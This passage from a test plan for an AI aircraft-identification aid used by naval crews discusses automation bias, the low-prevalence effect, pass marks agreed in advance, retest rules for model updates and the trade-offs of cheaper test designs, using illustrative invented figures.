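| Test score, 25% wrong labels | 0.81 | 0.765 |
| Reweighted to 10% wrong labels | 0.852 | 0.858 |

The aid appears to do harm in the raw scores but to help very slightly in the reweighted ones. Reporting only the raw scores would be misleading, and so would reweighting only the scores of the crews with the aid.

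Reweighting assumes that *s* and *c* stay the same when errors become rarer. They probably don't, because people check less when checking seldom finds anything. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people, mostly students, chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The software's advice was reliable 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Participants with the more detailed display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 65% from the more reliable software. Those with the plainer display showed no detectable change. Novices also may not behave like watch crews.

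Research on professionals at work also suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the radiologists later read just those 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The second session was also plainly an experiment rather than real work, but one would expect people to take more care with apparently real patients.

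The effect may be much larger when items are very rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Expertise does not dependably protect against the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect, so its average size is probably overstated.

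Wrong labels and hostile aircraft are both rarer at sea than in this test. A crew that seldom sees a wrong label may stop checking, which lowers *c*. A crew that seldom sees an attacker may become reluctant to call anything hostile, which would protect airliners but let more attackers through. The test could therefore overstate the danger to airliners and understate the danger from attackers.

A modest drop in *c* would eliminate the aid's accuracy advantage. If *c* is 15% at sea instead of 30%, accuracy with the aid is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.843, slightly below the 0.852 that crews achieve without it.

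Seeding so many errors can also bias *s*. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than no aid. The aid in this test is right 75% of the time, which is at the edge of that range. Some crews may stop trusting the labels and reject correct ones that they would have accepted at sea.

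The kind of seeded error matters too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planting extra targets in laboratory letter searches made people better at finding rare targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. If every seeded error were an airliner labeled hostile, the test would train crews to catch that mistake while measuring them on it. This plan mixes the types of error, which weakens the effect but cannot remove it.

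The plan therefore adds an ordinary watch with the aid before the two sessions. Each crew handles 100 tracks over four hours, few of them hostile, and the aid mislabels ten. The watch comes first because a crew that has just seen ten wrong labels in 40 tracks will not forget it by the next day. The twelve crews will see 120 wrong labels on the watch and another 120 in the session with the aid, which is probably enough to detect a fall in *c* from 30% to 15%. If *c* is clearly lower on the watch, testers should use the watch's figure for the forecast and treat the session's figure as the best the crews can do when they are alert.

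### Pass marks set in advance

Testers, the program office and the fleet agree on the pass marks before the first crew arrives, and put them in writing with the analysis plan. Otherwise, anyone who wants the aid adopted can later point to whichever measure came out well. Medical journals have a similar safeguard. The reporting guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends that researchers say where readers can find the full protocol and statistical plan.

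The table shows the marks for this aid, with invented results. The first and last rows are reweighted to the field error rate. The value of *c* was about the same on the ordinary watch as in the session.

| Measure | Pass mark | Without the aid | With the aid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified correctly and in time | Higher with the aid, with the whole 95% interval above zero | 70% | 82% | Pass |
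| Answers before the deadline | At least 90% | 82% | 95% | Pass |
| Correct on tracks the aid mislabels | No more than 15 points below crews without the aid | 60% | 30% | Fail |
| Orders to fire on friendly or neutral aircraft | None with the aid | None | None | Pass |
| Attackers missed or identified too late | No more than without the aid | 33% | 24% | Pass |

The aid fails, although it passes four of the five marks and makes crews much faster. It has to meet every mark, because greater speed on easy tracks does not compensate for accepting a false label on an airliner. Unaided crews identified 60% of the mislabelled tracks correctly and aided crews only 30%, so the label is drawing crews away from evidence they would otherwise have used. If unaided crews had also managed only 30%, there would have been little evidence to contradict the label, and blaming the aid would have been unfair.

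The natural next step is to change the display or the training, then repeat the session with new tracks. The fleet could also hide the label near airline routes if most of the accepted errors in the log happened there.

The test plan needs a rule for what happens when a crew breaks the limit on orders to fire at harmless aircraft. If crews fired on 2% of the harmless aircraft that the aid labeled hostile, a test with 72 such tracks would still have a 23% chance of producing no such orders (0.98⁷²). If they fired on only 0.5%, there would be a 30% chance of at least one. A single order should therefore stop approval until an independent panel has replayed the event and established why the crew fired, but it should not be enough on its own to reject the aid.

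### When an update needs a new test

Kapusta and colleagues argue that approval of an AI system should depend on continued checks, some at regular intervals and some after particular events. For this aid, the most frequent event is a new version of the model. Repeating the whole test each time would take twelve crews away from their ships for three days, so the plan matches the retest to the change:

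| Change | Test of the model alone | Test with crews |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code, identical labels and timing | Confirm that the labels match | None |
| Retrained model, same display | Full set of secret tracks | Six crews with seeded errors, if the errors have changed |
| New icons, wording, explanations or delay | None | Six crews, with and without the change |
| New radar, region or enemy tactics | Full set with new tracks | Full test |
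| No change for a year | Recent recordings | Six crews on an ordinary watch |

Average accuracy is a poor trigger for the second row because it can stay the same while the errors change. Suppose the old and new versions each mislabel 300 of 3,000 secret tracks, but only 100 of those tracks are the same. Both versions are 90% accurate, but no crew has seen 200 of the new version's 300 errors. Testers should compare the versions track by track and call in crews if the new one makes a different kind of mistake or labels more harmless aircraft hostile in any region. An improvement can also justify a retest, because crews may check a better aid less often.

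Ships at sea can supply part of the evidence. Porter and colleagues suggest fielding a system's least risky functions first, while it records what it would have done with riskier ones. A new version of the aid could run in the background beside the old one for a month and log its labels. Analysts could later compare these labels with flight plans and other records. This would measure the new version's accuracy on real traffic without putting anyone at risk, but it would not measure *s* or *c*, because no crew would see the labels.

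### What a cheaper test gives up

The full plan takes 36 crew-days because each of the twelve crews needs one day for the ordinary watch and one for each session. A program that cannot get that many can reduce the number in several ways, some more harmful than others.

Using six crews instead of twelve halves the cost. But on the cautious assumption about η, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect rises to about 18 points, so the test would probably miss the 12-point gain in this example. It could still detect a very large fall in *c*, so six crews are reasonable for a retest but not for a first approval.

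Dropping the ordinary watch would cut the crew-days by a third, but the forecast of performance in service would then depend on reweighting the remaining test results. That may be acceptable for an aid that makes errors often, because test conditions would then be close to those at sea, but it is a poor choice for an aid that is right 99% of the time.

Dropping the session without the aid also saves a third, but it removes the comparison that the test exists to make.

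Crews would be easier to recruit if the test used laptops instead of the ship simulator, because they could take part in port. But the laptop test would lack the radio calls, the other screens and the competing demands that leave little time for checking, so *c* would probably come out too high. Failing the laptop test is therefore good evidence against the aid, but passing it is only a reason to go on to the simulator.

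If the budget allows only one session with the aid and one without, testers should keep the seeded errors and show both groups the same tracks. They can still find out whether crews with the aid are less likely than crews without it to correctly identify the tracks the aid gets wrong.
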